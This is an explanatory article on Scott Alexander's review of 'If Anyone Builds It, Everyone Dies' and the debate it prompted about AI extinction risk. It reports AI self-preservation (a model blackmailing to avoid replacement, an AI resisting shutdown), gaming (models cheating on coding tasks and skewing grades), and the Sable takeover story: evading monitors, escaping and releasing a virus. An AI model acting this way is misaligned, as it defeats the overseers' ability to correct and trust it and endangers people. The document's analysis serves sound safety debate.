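# Scott Alexander's review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

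## The book, its authors and the reviewer

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building a superintelligence with today's methods would kill every human. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Both authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Little, Brown and Company published the book on 16 September 2025, and it was on the New York Times best-seller list by early October.

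Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a few days before it went on sale. He takes the danger seriously and recommends the book to general readers. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI might wipe out humanity, but he puts the chance far lower than they do. They also disagree about how much warning there would be and what to do in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, while Alexander is looking for gradual remedies.

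### What the book claims

The book's title leaves out two conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* adds them in brackets: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions and with anything close to current techniques. Soares gave much the same conditions on the podcast Clearer Thinking, referring to modern methods and the present understanding of AI, "or lack of understanding". The title's "anyone" does apply to every builder. The authors' wording, quoted in a LessWrong reader's review of the book, begins with "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", so it makes no difference whether the builder is careless or well-meaning.

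The conditions matter because they allow for the possibility of a safe superintelligence. *The Problem*, an introduction that MIRI wrote separately from the book and reposted a month before the book's publication, says that MIRI expects safe ways of building such an AI to exist in principle. MIRI considers them a long-term hope, beyond the reach of today's laboratories. A critic who replies that people might one day build a safe superintelligence therefore does not contradict the thesis. The thesis also does not depend on a date, because it is about what happens once somebody succeeds. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took more than twenty.

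Mowshowitz accepts all this with one amendment: he would add "probably" before "dies". Alexander would need a weaker word than that.

The British publisher Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page lists the book's three parts as the theory and evidence, one possible extinction scenario, and what survival would take. The scenario is a story about an AI named Sable that takes over the world. The authors propose an international treaty as the remedy and have put a draft on the book's website. Article I of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* bars parties from developing superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances toward it.

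### The argument, step by step

Alignment means getting an AI to want, and do, what its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can currently do this for a superintelligence and that failure would be fatal. They reach that conclusion through several separate claims, and a reader can accept some and doubt others.

MIRI claims that AI will not stop at the human level, and gives the board game Go as an example. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The later AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training that used no human games. Success at a board game is weak evidence about science or politics, but MIRI also has an argument from hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times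 the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

Alexander quotes at length the book's parable about what intelligence can do. This part of his review survives under the *mink* entry of Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, part of an archive of his blog. In the parable, gods play a game with Earth's species as their pieces. The god of the apes announces that his creatures will walk on the moon in two million years. The redwood-god objects that he cannot see where in the ape's metabolism the rocket fuel gets made.

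Engineers make a modern AI by running a learning procedure over enormous quantities of data, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. MIRI describes such systems as "grown". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has compared this to designing the principle of evolution. He says that people designed the learning algorithm but do not really understand how the resulting networks work. When a chatbot threatens a journalist, its makers cannot find a faulty line of code to delete. They can train the system more and see whether the threats stop. MIRI adds that training against bad thoughts may only hide them.

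Another claim is that training for success produces something like wants, which need not involve feelings. MIRI says that an AI shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and switches plans as soon as one is blocked. Training rewards success, and on a long task full of surprises, a system that keeps looking for a way round each obstacle will succeed more often than one that loses track of its goal, so training favours persistence. Companies want this persistence because an AI that can complete a large engineering project is worth a great deal of money.

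People can be obstacles too. Someone who tries to shut the AI down or retrain it toward a different goal makes its present goal less likely to come about. An AI that is good at getting past obstacles has a reason to get past that person, even without an instinct for self-preservation.

Such persistence would be welcome if the AI wanted the right things. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it will not, and their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured one thing, the spread of genes, but it produced a jumble of drives such as hunger, lust, the love of status and a taste for sugar and fat. Those drives served reproduction well enough in the conditions that shaped them, but people later invented contraception and junk food, and some took vows of celibacy. In Alexander's summary, one can tell a story afterwards about how selection led to each modern ambition, but nobody could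 have predicted them beforehand. An AI trained to follow commands or to score well on tests might likewise end up with wants only loosely related to either.

MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. The old warning about careless wishes concerns outer alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because developers are nowhere near being able to give a machine a goal that it would then carry out. *A Review of Nina Panickssery's Review of Scott Alexander's Review*, whose author had read the book early, makes the same point against a critic who had not. It argues that even a perfect statement of what people want, with perfect examples, would not guarantee an AI that pursues it.

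The book illustrates the gap with an imaginary chatbot called Mink, trained to maximise how much users engage in conversation, and Alexander retells its four versions. With no complications, a superintelligent Mink keeps humans in cages and makes them chat delightedly around the clock. With one minor complication, Mink prefers artificial partners, as some men prefer cartoon women to real ones, so it kills the humans and talks to AIs it has made. With a modest complication, strings of nonsense trigger Mink's sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids trigger human reward, and it spends eternity receiving nonsense. With a big complication, Mink likes its partners angry, for no reason anyone can give. Yudkowsky and Soares use this last version to show how far wants can drift, since human wants strayed from reproduction at least as oddly. They expect a real system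 to have many complications of various sizes. They also expect that Mink, while still in training, would profess a love of good chats with humans, because that answer pleases the company.

Alexander thinks the book does this part remarkably well. He also wonders whether it is the part most people doubt.

The authors link an AI's strange wants to human extinction through resources. Energy, materials and influence help with nearly any goal. Humans depend on many of the same resources and might interfere, so a superintelligence that cared nothing for them, even if it didn't hate them, would have reason to take what they need and no reason to stop. In one of the endings Alexander describes, people die because waste heat from the AI's industry has boiled the oceans. The authors do not claim to know the exact route to extinction, but a person playing Stockfish can also predict losing without being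 able to predict its moves. The review of Panickssery's review calls the book's reasons for expecting deaths at this step standard and fine as far as they go, but its author wanted more on why literally everyone would die instead of most people.

The remaining claim is that there is no second try. In machine learning, engineers normally adjust a misbehaving system until it works. MIRI argues that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence do not show up while an AI is too weak to do serious harm. People would then have to solve them on the "first critical try", with a system they had never encountered before and which would resist correction if its goals were wrong. Without this claim, the others might describe nothing worse than a run of bad products that somebody eventually fixes. Alexander has the most trouble following this part of the argument. He says he does not understand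 why the authors expect a single AI to go from harmless to dangerous too fast for anyone to notice.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and founded LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate goes on. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that he began his career trying to build an AI of general, superhuman ability, came to think that it would be very hard to control and possibly deadly, and turned to safety research and to warning others. He has since become more pessimistic in public. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an ostensibly joking post of 1 April 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

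Soares is MIRI's president (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). He worked at Microsoft and Google before spending more than a decade on alignment. Alexander credits him with much of the book's readability. In the closing verdict, which appears in the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Nate Soares* entry, Alexander describes Yudkowsky as capable of both leaps of genius and long digressions about his opponents' stupidity, and Soares as equally thoughtful and more measured.

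MIRI was working on AI safety before almost anyone else, and it now stands somewhat apart from the rest of the field. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's unfavourable review of the book, more mainstream safety organisations think MIRI's position means abandoning valuable work for policies that governments could not carry out and that would ruin the world economy if they did.

### Scott Alexander and his review

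Alexander had been reading Yudkowsky for years when he reviewed the book. In a post excerpted in the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Eliezer* entry, he wrote that half of what he knows comes from the Sequences, Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays on how to reason, and the other half from a basic medical education. He had also spent years explaining Yudkowsky's disputes with other AI researchers to a wider audience. But he never accepted all of Yudkowsky's conclusions. In April 2023 he wrote that ideally the world would spend ten or twenty years developing AI very slowly, while doing a great deal of alignment work, and then go ahead. He was already worried that opponents of AI might go too far and stop it for good.

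In 2024, Alexander was helping to decide which AI safety projects should get grants, and he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than a group with Harvard graduates or a celebrity spokesman. MIRI answered "moral clarity". He tells this story at the start of the review, which Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025) carries as an audio reading, to introduce two camps. MIRI wants AI capabilities research to stop now. Most other people in AI safety, including Alexander, are unsure what to do and want the least bad incremental steps until the danger is easier to see. He calls them incrementalists.

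Alexander had also joined the team behind AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that describes how superintelligence might arrive over a few years. He says he joined because the team had learned to tell stories about superintelligence that did not sound like bad science fiction. This gave him a standard for judging the Sable story and an alternative scenario for how things might go wrong, in which an AI gradually becomes misaligned and companies hand it the economy because it is profitable. When he compares the two scenarios, he is therefore comparing the book with his own team's work. He describes himself as a "boring moderate" with a probability of doom under 25% and good relations with AI companies.

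The archive dates the written review to 11 September 2025, and the podcast followed on 12 September, four days before the book came out. After describing the two camps, Alexander gives his own version of the standard case for worrying about AI and asks why sensible people dismiss most predictions of catastrophe. He then turns to the book's argument, including the evolution comparison and Mink, followed by the Sable story and the treaty. He finds the book impressive despite his complaints and would be comfortable giving it to ordinary people as an introduction to the subject.

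## How likely is catastrophe, and does the book prove its case?

### Two numbers

Early in the review, Alexander writes that most people in AI safety, himself included, see "some chance, 5 or 15 or 30 percent" that AI turns against humanity in a catastrophic way. He guesses that MIRI would say 95% to 99%, though he calls it "kind of cagey" about its own figure in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's text of the review.

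A person's probability of doom, or p(doom), is their estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. Alexander's has fallen over the years. In March 2023 he said about 33% if forced to choose, and admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. By the time of the review, his estimate was under 25%. In *My AI Opinions*, a list of forecasts he published in June 2026, he put it at 20%.

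He explains there that the 20% is his estimate of the chance that the first AIs past a point of no return will want to eliminate people. After that point, people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to do so. If companies did only the safety work that ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50%. His basic reason for the lower figure is that AI might solve the alignment problem first. An AI no smarter than the best human researchers might be enough, because a company could run millions of copies to do what would amount to centuries of work. He acknowledges that this could fail, because alignment research is more philosophical than most of the work companies train AI to do, and a misaligned AI might do it badly on purpose.

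Alexander puts the chance of extinction at about 20%. If humanity survives, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a partly misaligned AI or a regime with abhorrent values. Thirty percent of the remaining 80% is 24 points, so his numbers imply about a 44% chance of some permanent disaster. He doesn't treat them as precise, and even wonders whether he is attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

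The book's thesis is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, not whether anybody will, so it isn't quite comparable to Alexander's figure. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, stresses this in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, where he writes that people like him predict "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". Someone who is 98% sure of the thesis but sees a 50% chance of a lasting worldwide ban would put the probability of doom at 49%.

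Alexander expects the methods to improve. In the future he considers most likely, automated researchers start work in the early 2030s and get good at detecting deception in AI before superintelligence arrives. That success would arguably be consistent with the book's thesis, so part of the gap between 20% and 95% comes from the two sides estimating different things. Most of it is real disagreement, though, because MIRI thinks that any achievable progress in alignment research will be far too small.

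### What Alexander accepts and what he finds missing

Alexander mostly accepts the basic argument. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki preserves, he says that it mostly matches his own version of the standard case. He focuses on an objection that doesn't dispute any step of that case. People hear many predictions of catastrophe, such as falling sperm counts, dying bees or a political movement that will end free society. Each has a literature too large for most non-experts to work through, and advocates who say that even a 5–10% risk might justify drastic change. Most people shrug and wait for firmer evidence. When asked to justify this, they resort to what Alexander calls "insane moon arguments", such as a rule that nobody may ever say something will destroy humanity.

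Alexander thinks that without the habit of shrugging off warnings, people would have changed everything dozens of times to prevent disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation led governments to forcibly sterilise millions of people, and a serious global response would have been far worse. But the habit failed when COVID was still confined to China and the media kept calling the danger speculative. So he suggests that a convincing book might spend less time on why alignment is hard and more on why people should make an exception for AI.

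Alexander's own case for the exception is modest. He compares it to knowing that blood pouring from the eyes calls for an ambulance and a twinge in the toe does not. He thinks the world spends too little on preventing apocalypses in general, and that AI is more concerning than sperm counts. He adds that acting beforehand is especially important with AI because a superintelligence could easily outmaneuver people. He imagines a sceptic answering that he learned about AI in his twenties, when everyone needs a crusade, and now that he is older dismisses other people's catastrophes after a shallow look. He agrees that all this may sound "wishy-washy".

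Alexander writes that he is "not sure" the book does better. He admires its treatment of misalignment but has no patience with the next chapter, which answers objections from around 2005, such as the claim that nobody would be stupid enough to let a dangerous AI use the internet or go near a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with ingenious ways for an AI to break out. Alexander thinks the only reasonable answer now is "lol", since investors would compete to build the factories for it.

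His demand for an exception may be a little unfair to the authors. People need a rule for ignoring predicted catastrophes when they can't judge the details, and a book that let them judge the details would make the rule unnecessary. But Alexander is surely right to doubt that ordinary readers get that far in any of these debates. He finds no flaw in the argument about misalignment, though he thinks a reader who began unconcerned could finish this part of the book still unconcerned. Even *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends the book, says his review did a reasonable job of probing the disagreements.

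### Five ways to be saved

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is far more optimistic than Alexander. He puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, though he considers even that an insane risk and wants the world to do much more about it. He reaches the figure by listing five things that might save humanity and giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed. Harms quotes the list and discussed its meaning with him.

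| What might save humanity | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The objection behind the list is that a long chain of uncertain steps has a low overall probability. If extinction required five independent steps, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of all five would be about 33%. At 99% each, it would be about 95%, the bottom of the range Alexander guesses for MIRI. A critic can therefore grant that every step is likely and still find MIRI's confidence hard to justify, because few claims about a machine that nobody has built deserve a probability as high as 99%.

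Yudkowsky named this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years ago, and Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog commits it. People tend to give middling probabilities to whatever someone asks them about, so multiplying the probabilities of enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Harms shows that the same method can also make extinction look likely. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of survival feels about right for any one year, the chance of extinction comes out at 63%, even though the calculation adds no information about AI.

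The steps also depend on each other. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes full account of what has already gone wrong, but people often adjust too little. If ordinary training had failed to make AI safe, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, so the better methods would be less likely to work. Bentham's Bulldog says he has allowed for this, yet he gives ordinary training and the better methods the same 70% chance of success. If he halved the chances that the better methods and the shutdown would work, his 2.6% estimate would rise to about 10%.

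The 80% illustration also changes if the steps depend on each other. Suppose the whole problem is equally likely to be hard or fairly easy. Each step has a probability of 99% if it is hard and 61% if it is fairly easy. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance of all five is now about 52%, because the steps tend to happen or fail to happen together.

Harms also replies that catastrophe could happen in many ways. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 30% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 83%. Harms's own examples include people using an obedient superintelligence for a horrific purpose, a single rogue AI among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human control as people try to keep up. Bentham's Bulldog does count misuse separately, at 8%, which brings his total to around 10%.

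Routes can also depend on each other, and this time dependence lowers the result. If each route has a 55% chance in the hard case and a 5% chance in the easy one, the average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one happens falls from 83% to about 60%. Some of Harms's routes also end with humans losing power but staying alive, so they support a high probability of doom better than they support the title's claim that everyone dies.

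Alexander himself relied on a chain of conditions in *My AI Opinions*. He can think of many ways for humanity to win, and misalignment would have to get past all of them. But he is wary of multiplying probabilities. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return, yet he doesn't cut his 20% estimate to 12% to account for it. This is partly because a pause is more likely in worlds where alignment was already going to go better, and partly because it would mostly delay the danger.

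The optimistic case also depends on several claims all being true. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in everything that would have to hold for a race to superintelligence to end well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that 10% is not what Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing for. Both seem right, since a 10% chance of ruin is enough to make the race look reckless but is far below the confidence that MacAskill was disputing.

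Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is lower than MIRI's mostly because of the two rows about making AI safe. Without them, his estimate would be about 29%. He thinks today's models are friendly because training pushes them towards behaviour that people like. Harms replies that several models have been openly antisocial, including Microsoft's Sydney and xAI's Grok, and that the rest look safe because they are too weak to do real harm. Training on human approval also rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear, so an AI trained by slaveholders, he says, would have learned to argue for slavery.

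Alexander is somewhere between them on this question. He finds current language models surprisingly friendly and takes some comfort from that, but he notes that many already cheat on their tasks. His 50% estimate for a world with only commercial incentives is far from either man's view.

### A claim about the world or a degree of confidence

Bentham's Bulldog also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of overconfidence. Harms answers that they set out to show that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, and did not try to settle the separate matter of whether readers should be more than 90% sure. Their pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because no single book on a wild and controversial topic should leave anyone extremely confident.

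The distinction is fair, but the authors do not keep to it. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, they say that the fate of humanity after superintelligence can be "an easy call" for someone with enough background knowledge, and that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Both are claims about how certain one can be, so a reader may ask for evidence that justifies that certainty. The years of failed attempts are evidence for the people who made them, but someone who has only the book can't inspect them.

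Harms was answering a different critic, and his reply does little to rebut Alexander. Alexander complains that the authors have not shown why people should treat this warning differently from all the others, and that complaint would stand even if they had claimed only a 50% chance of catastrophe. If anything, Harms's reply helps Alexander, because by Harms's standard a reader who finishes the book thinking catastrophe is 20% likely need not have misunderstood it.

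Mowshowitz wants "probably" in the title, so he is less sure than the authors, but "probably" means more than half, which puts his estimate well above Alexander's. He calls the outcome "highly overdetermined" by default, meaning that many separate causes lead to it. He concludes that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would be highly unwise, and this conclusion doesn't require a 95% chance of catastrophe. The LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* similarly holds that the title is probably true and that the authors, given what they know, are not unreasonable to be more confident.

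Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had not finished the book, commented under that post that putting the chance of catastrophe above 98% is unreasonable, but that more than 20% is "highly defensible" and enough to argue for many of the same conclusions. He sees Yudkowsky as assuming that most of the minds an AI might have would not care about humans, and he finds this far from obvious.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he considers an AI takeover much less likely than the book's authors do because he expects many opportunities to reduce the risk between now and superintelligence.

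## Would there be warnings and time to learn?

### The Sable story

People could use those opportunities only if AI became dangerous slowly enough. In the book's story it happens overnight. The company Galvanic has built an AI, Sable, that has a long-term memory and does much of its reasoning in an internal code instead of English. Galvanic's engineers have a new technique, parallel scaling, which lets many instances of Sable reason together and makes it abruptly more capable. One night they set Sable to work on some very hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips.

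Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and has tools for monitoring its thoughts, but both fail during the night. Sable works out that it wants more skills, finds a way to influence its own training, and develops new concepts that the monitoring tools can't interpret. It gets out of the company's computers and spends months gathering resources, trying many schemes so that no single one has to succeed. Eventually it spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer and uses the emergency to justify taking control. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* points out that the first targets are AI researchers. Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent only after people have lost control.

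Alexander complains that this sounds like dramatic science fiction and depends too heavily on parallel scaling. The technique causes the sudden jump that puzzles him. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question on LessWrong, quotes his review describing this jump as "from zero to scary". Readers who expect steady progress have to accept a convenient invention before the trouble starts, and if they don't believe in it, they can stop worrying.

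Mowshowitz answers that the argument doesn't depend on most of the story's details. He says Yudkowsky and Soares keep making things harder for Sable than they would be in reality, to show that it would win anyway. He expects people to hand control to AI without a plague to persuade them. He also notes that signs of parallel scaling appeared after the two wrote the story, such as Google DeepMind's Deep Think, which works along several lines of reasoning at once. Deep Think is good evidence that companies will develop such techniques, but it did not turn Google's model into anything like Sable, so it does little to support the sudden jump that bothered Alexander.

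Mowshowitz agrees that some parts of the plot matter: Sable's instances all work toward the same goal, Sable gets well ahead of rival AIs, and nobody organises an effective response. The internal code may matter too, because developers can read at least some of a model's reasoning if it is in English.

The video makers AI in Context left out several of these inventions when they retold the story. Their Sable reasons in text, runs as many separate copies and retrains its own weights. Their document *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. Leaving out the inventions makes the story easier to believe, but it also gives Galvanic a better chance of noticing what Sable is doing.

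### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before and After the point where an AI could kill everyone if it tried. The "first critical try" comes at that point because engineers can improve a safety method that fails Before, but nobody would survive a serious failure After.

The authors compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can run every test they like on the ground, but they can correct much less after launch. MIRI's online supplement to the book gives the example of a colleague named Bob. If people let Bob play at being dictator of their town and found him considerate, they would learn little about how he would behave as the real dictator of a country. An AI with no chance of taking over has little to gain by trying, so its good behaviour might not last once it could win.

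Gradualists reply that weaker AIs will fail visibly and teach researchers what to fix. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* also quotes, accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano agrees with the first claim and disagrees with the second, and most of the book's gradualist critics could say the same.

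Alexander had argued with the authors about this before he wrote his review and came away unconvinced. Shlegeris recommends a back-and-forth between Alexander and Yudkowsky to readers who want the details. Alexander writes that the best he can do is point to MIRI's Sharp Left Turn essay and see whether his readers understand it better than he does. The essay argues that an AI's abilities may start to carry over to new areas while its alignment does not.

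Yudkowsky would probably say that Alexander is looking for the wrong thing. He has complained that whenever he describes the gap between Before and After, some audiences take it as a claim about how fast AI will improve or whether a single AI will dominate. He means that conditions differ between the two, and that change could be slow.

### From today's techniques to everyone dying

Shlegeris objects that the book switches between two versions of the claim in its title. One is limited to techniques like today's, and he is quite sympathetic to it. The other has no conditions and requires an extra premise.

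One possible premise is that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AI changes little before then. Shlegeris relied on this premise about five years before the book came out, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares did too when he worked with them. He now thinks they don't rely on it, because they decline to predict dates and don't want to argue that weaker AI will be unimportant.

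According to Shlegeris, Yudkowsky and Soares instead accept that the world may change a great deal but believe the changes won't save anyone. He disagrees. He imagines researchers who have worked with powerful AI for years and have often seen it do unintended things with noticeably bad results. He thinks they would be much better at controlling it than researchers are today. He sees a big gap in the book because Yudkowsky and Soares write almost nothing about this possibility.

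In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz objects that Shlegeris does not say what differences he expects. The objection is a little unfair, because Shlegeris does describe some. But he leaves it to other discussions to show that they would be enough.

Harms, who wrote *Contra Collier on IABIED*, concedes more to Shlegeris's side than Mowshowitz does. In the comments he calls it "dumb" to defend the book by saying it covers only current alignment techniques, because the important question is whether people will be skilled enough at alignment when somebody builds superintelligence. Harms thinks it may be easy to predict that a misaligned superintelligence would crush humanity, but not what state alignment research will be in by then. If he is right, the premise that Shlegeris rejects is a forecast about a research field, and it is hard to see how anyone could be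 nearly certain of it.

### One chance or many

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that people will have many chances. His main complaint is that the book's view is too "binary". He says AI has improved continuously so far, though exponentially, and its skills are uneven, so it will pass human experts at different tasks at different times. In computer security, for example, he expects AI to match a top expert, then a top team of hackers, and then the best national agencies. Defenders would have AI too, and researchers could see which alignment methods were still working at each stage.

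Barak changes the story about Bob to match. In his version, many generations of Bobs start as interns and go on to manage other Bobs, run a town and then govern a province. The last of them could surprise everyone only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds highly unlikely. He also doubts that Sable's sixteen hours could suddenly make a model misaligned, since they add little to the training that came before.

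He does not expect AI to be safe by default. He thinks that if alignment is failing, the harm will grow with AI's capabilities, and people will see many bad outcomes well before extinction. They might still explain the failures away, in which case, he says, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Yudkowsky replied under the post that a smooth path does not remove the gap between conditions where people can learn from failures and conditions where "failure kills the observer". Lessons learned under the first conditions still have to hold under the second, however gradually AI gets there.

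Another commenter imagines an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and then makes an all-out attempt, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its abilities have improved steadily. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If the attempt failed, the company could study it. But if the AI waits for 99%, the same trick would provoke an attempt with a 94% chance of success. The commenter adds that nobody would know the AI's threshold and that measuring its estimate might be impossible.

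Barak answers that the example assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. With many copies, and similar models from several companies, somebody would probably catch some of them trying to escape. An AI with goals of its own could also do plenty of harm short of taking over. He doesn't believe that a model would want only to control the world and yet be content to wait for a later model to seize it.

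Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, broadly agrees that people can study AIs that hide their intentions, but he describes a situation where this would be hard. Above some level of ability, AIs might be able to lie in wait undetected, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the AIs below the first level, and their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. The AIs they caught might also differ in important ways from those they missed.

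Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked with Alexander on AI 2027, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous, but he expects it to be too fast for the most useful kind of warning. In such a warning, an AI would scheme against its company, take over a data centre and cause more trouble before somebody shut it down. If he expected several such incidents before an AI could succeed, he would agree that people would have several opportunities to learn.

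Barak makes a good case that the first sign of trouble is unlikely to be the end of the world. He says less about whether the lessons from small failures would be enough to handle the largest one, which was Yudkowsky's question.

### Does the book need a sudden jump?

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, originally argued that it depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs until one exceeds all of humanity. Harms replied that Sable takes over without one, and that the authors deliberately wrote the story that way. Collier agreed that her wording had been too extreme, but she still thinks the scenario makes no sense without a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it.

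Her reason is that Sable gains the ability and the desire to escape in one night. If Sable were only doing more of what earlier models had done, studying those models should have helped Galvanic contain it. One commenter answers that ordinary releases already contain jumps of this size. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, he says, OpenAI added the use of outside tools, training on a private scratchpad for reasoning, and large amounts of AI-generated data. He expects real progress to be somewhat smoother than in the story, but he doesn't think the story requires magic.

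Collier also doubts that an AI can take over the world as soon as it is intelligent enough. The biologists she has asked are very sceptical that anyone could engineer diseases like Sable's without many slow laboratory experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of AIs that surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and what happens while AIs are in that range would depend on how people respond.

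Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. People already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid, because a miss kills everyone. He grants that a long period with weaker AIs would help, much as a video game player improves by fighting weaker enemies before the final one, but this practice doesn't give the player an extra attempt at the final fight.

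Harms is right that gradual progress does not by itself give people a second attempt. But the analogy doesn't show that the first attempt will fail, and Collier complains that the authors promised to show that. She would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

### Would people heed a warning?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that could move people to act. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz says very clear warning shots are already arriving and people are ignoring them. The book's historical example is leaded petrol, which companies kept selling for decades despite many signs that it was harmful. Harms sees a steady trickle of warning signs in AI, none blatant enough to make most developers change course.

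Cheating on programming tasks is one of those red flags. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that companies knew about the problem in models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but could not fix it before release. Collier thinks they could have solved it if they had made it a priority. If she is right, the problem was within reach of alignment research, but companies may not act on a warning even when they can.

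The newsletter Changing Lanes argued in its review of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When it reposted the review, it added that a newer report from Anthropic suggests this might be starting to happen. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgment would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. About 74% of their judgments were positive. The figure fell to 3% when Anthropic instead told the models, which had no memory of the earlier task, that a positive judgment would lead to punishment.

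A gradualist can be encouraged by this, because researchers found the bias with a harmless test and can repeat the test on later models to see whether a remedy works. MIRI can reply that finding a bias doesn't show how to remove it, and that a more capable AI might recognise the test and grade honestly until the stakes were real. The result is also a problem for plans to have AIs supervise other AIs, because a supervisor that changes its verdict to spare the author is not much use. Yudkowsky had never expected current alignment methods to work on a superintelligence, so all he learned from earlier Anthropic safety research was how early the dangers were appearing.

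Researchers have also tried to create warnings on purpose. In one Anthropic test, models working for an invented company resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said in an interview that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". This helps the gradualists' case, since people may take the risk seriously before a real disaster. But it also suggests that the ordinary signs had not been persuading policymakers, which is what MIRI would expect. A sceptic can also dismiss the blackmail because the researchers designed the test to make an impression.

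## A worldwide ban or gradual measures?

### The proposed ban

The last part of the book is about what policymakers should do if they take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. Governments would monitor every cluster with more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and would ban publishing research into more powerful AI. If a country built a data centre in defiance of the treaty, the others would destroy it, if necessary by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" (quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*). Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the risk of nuclear war because they think data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can.

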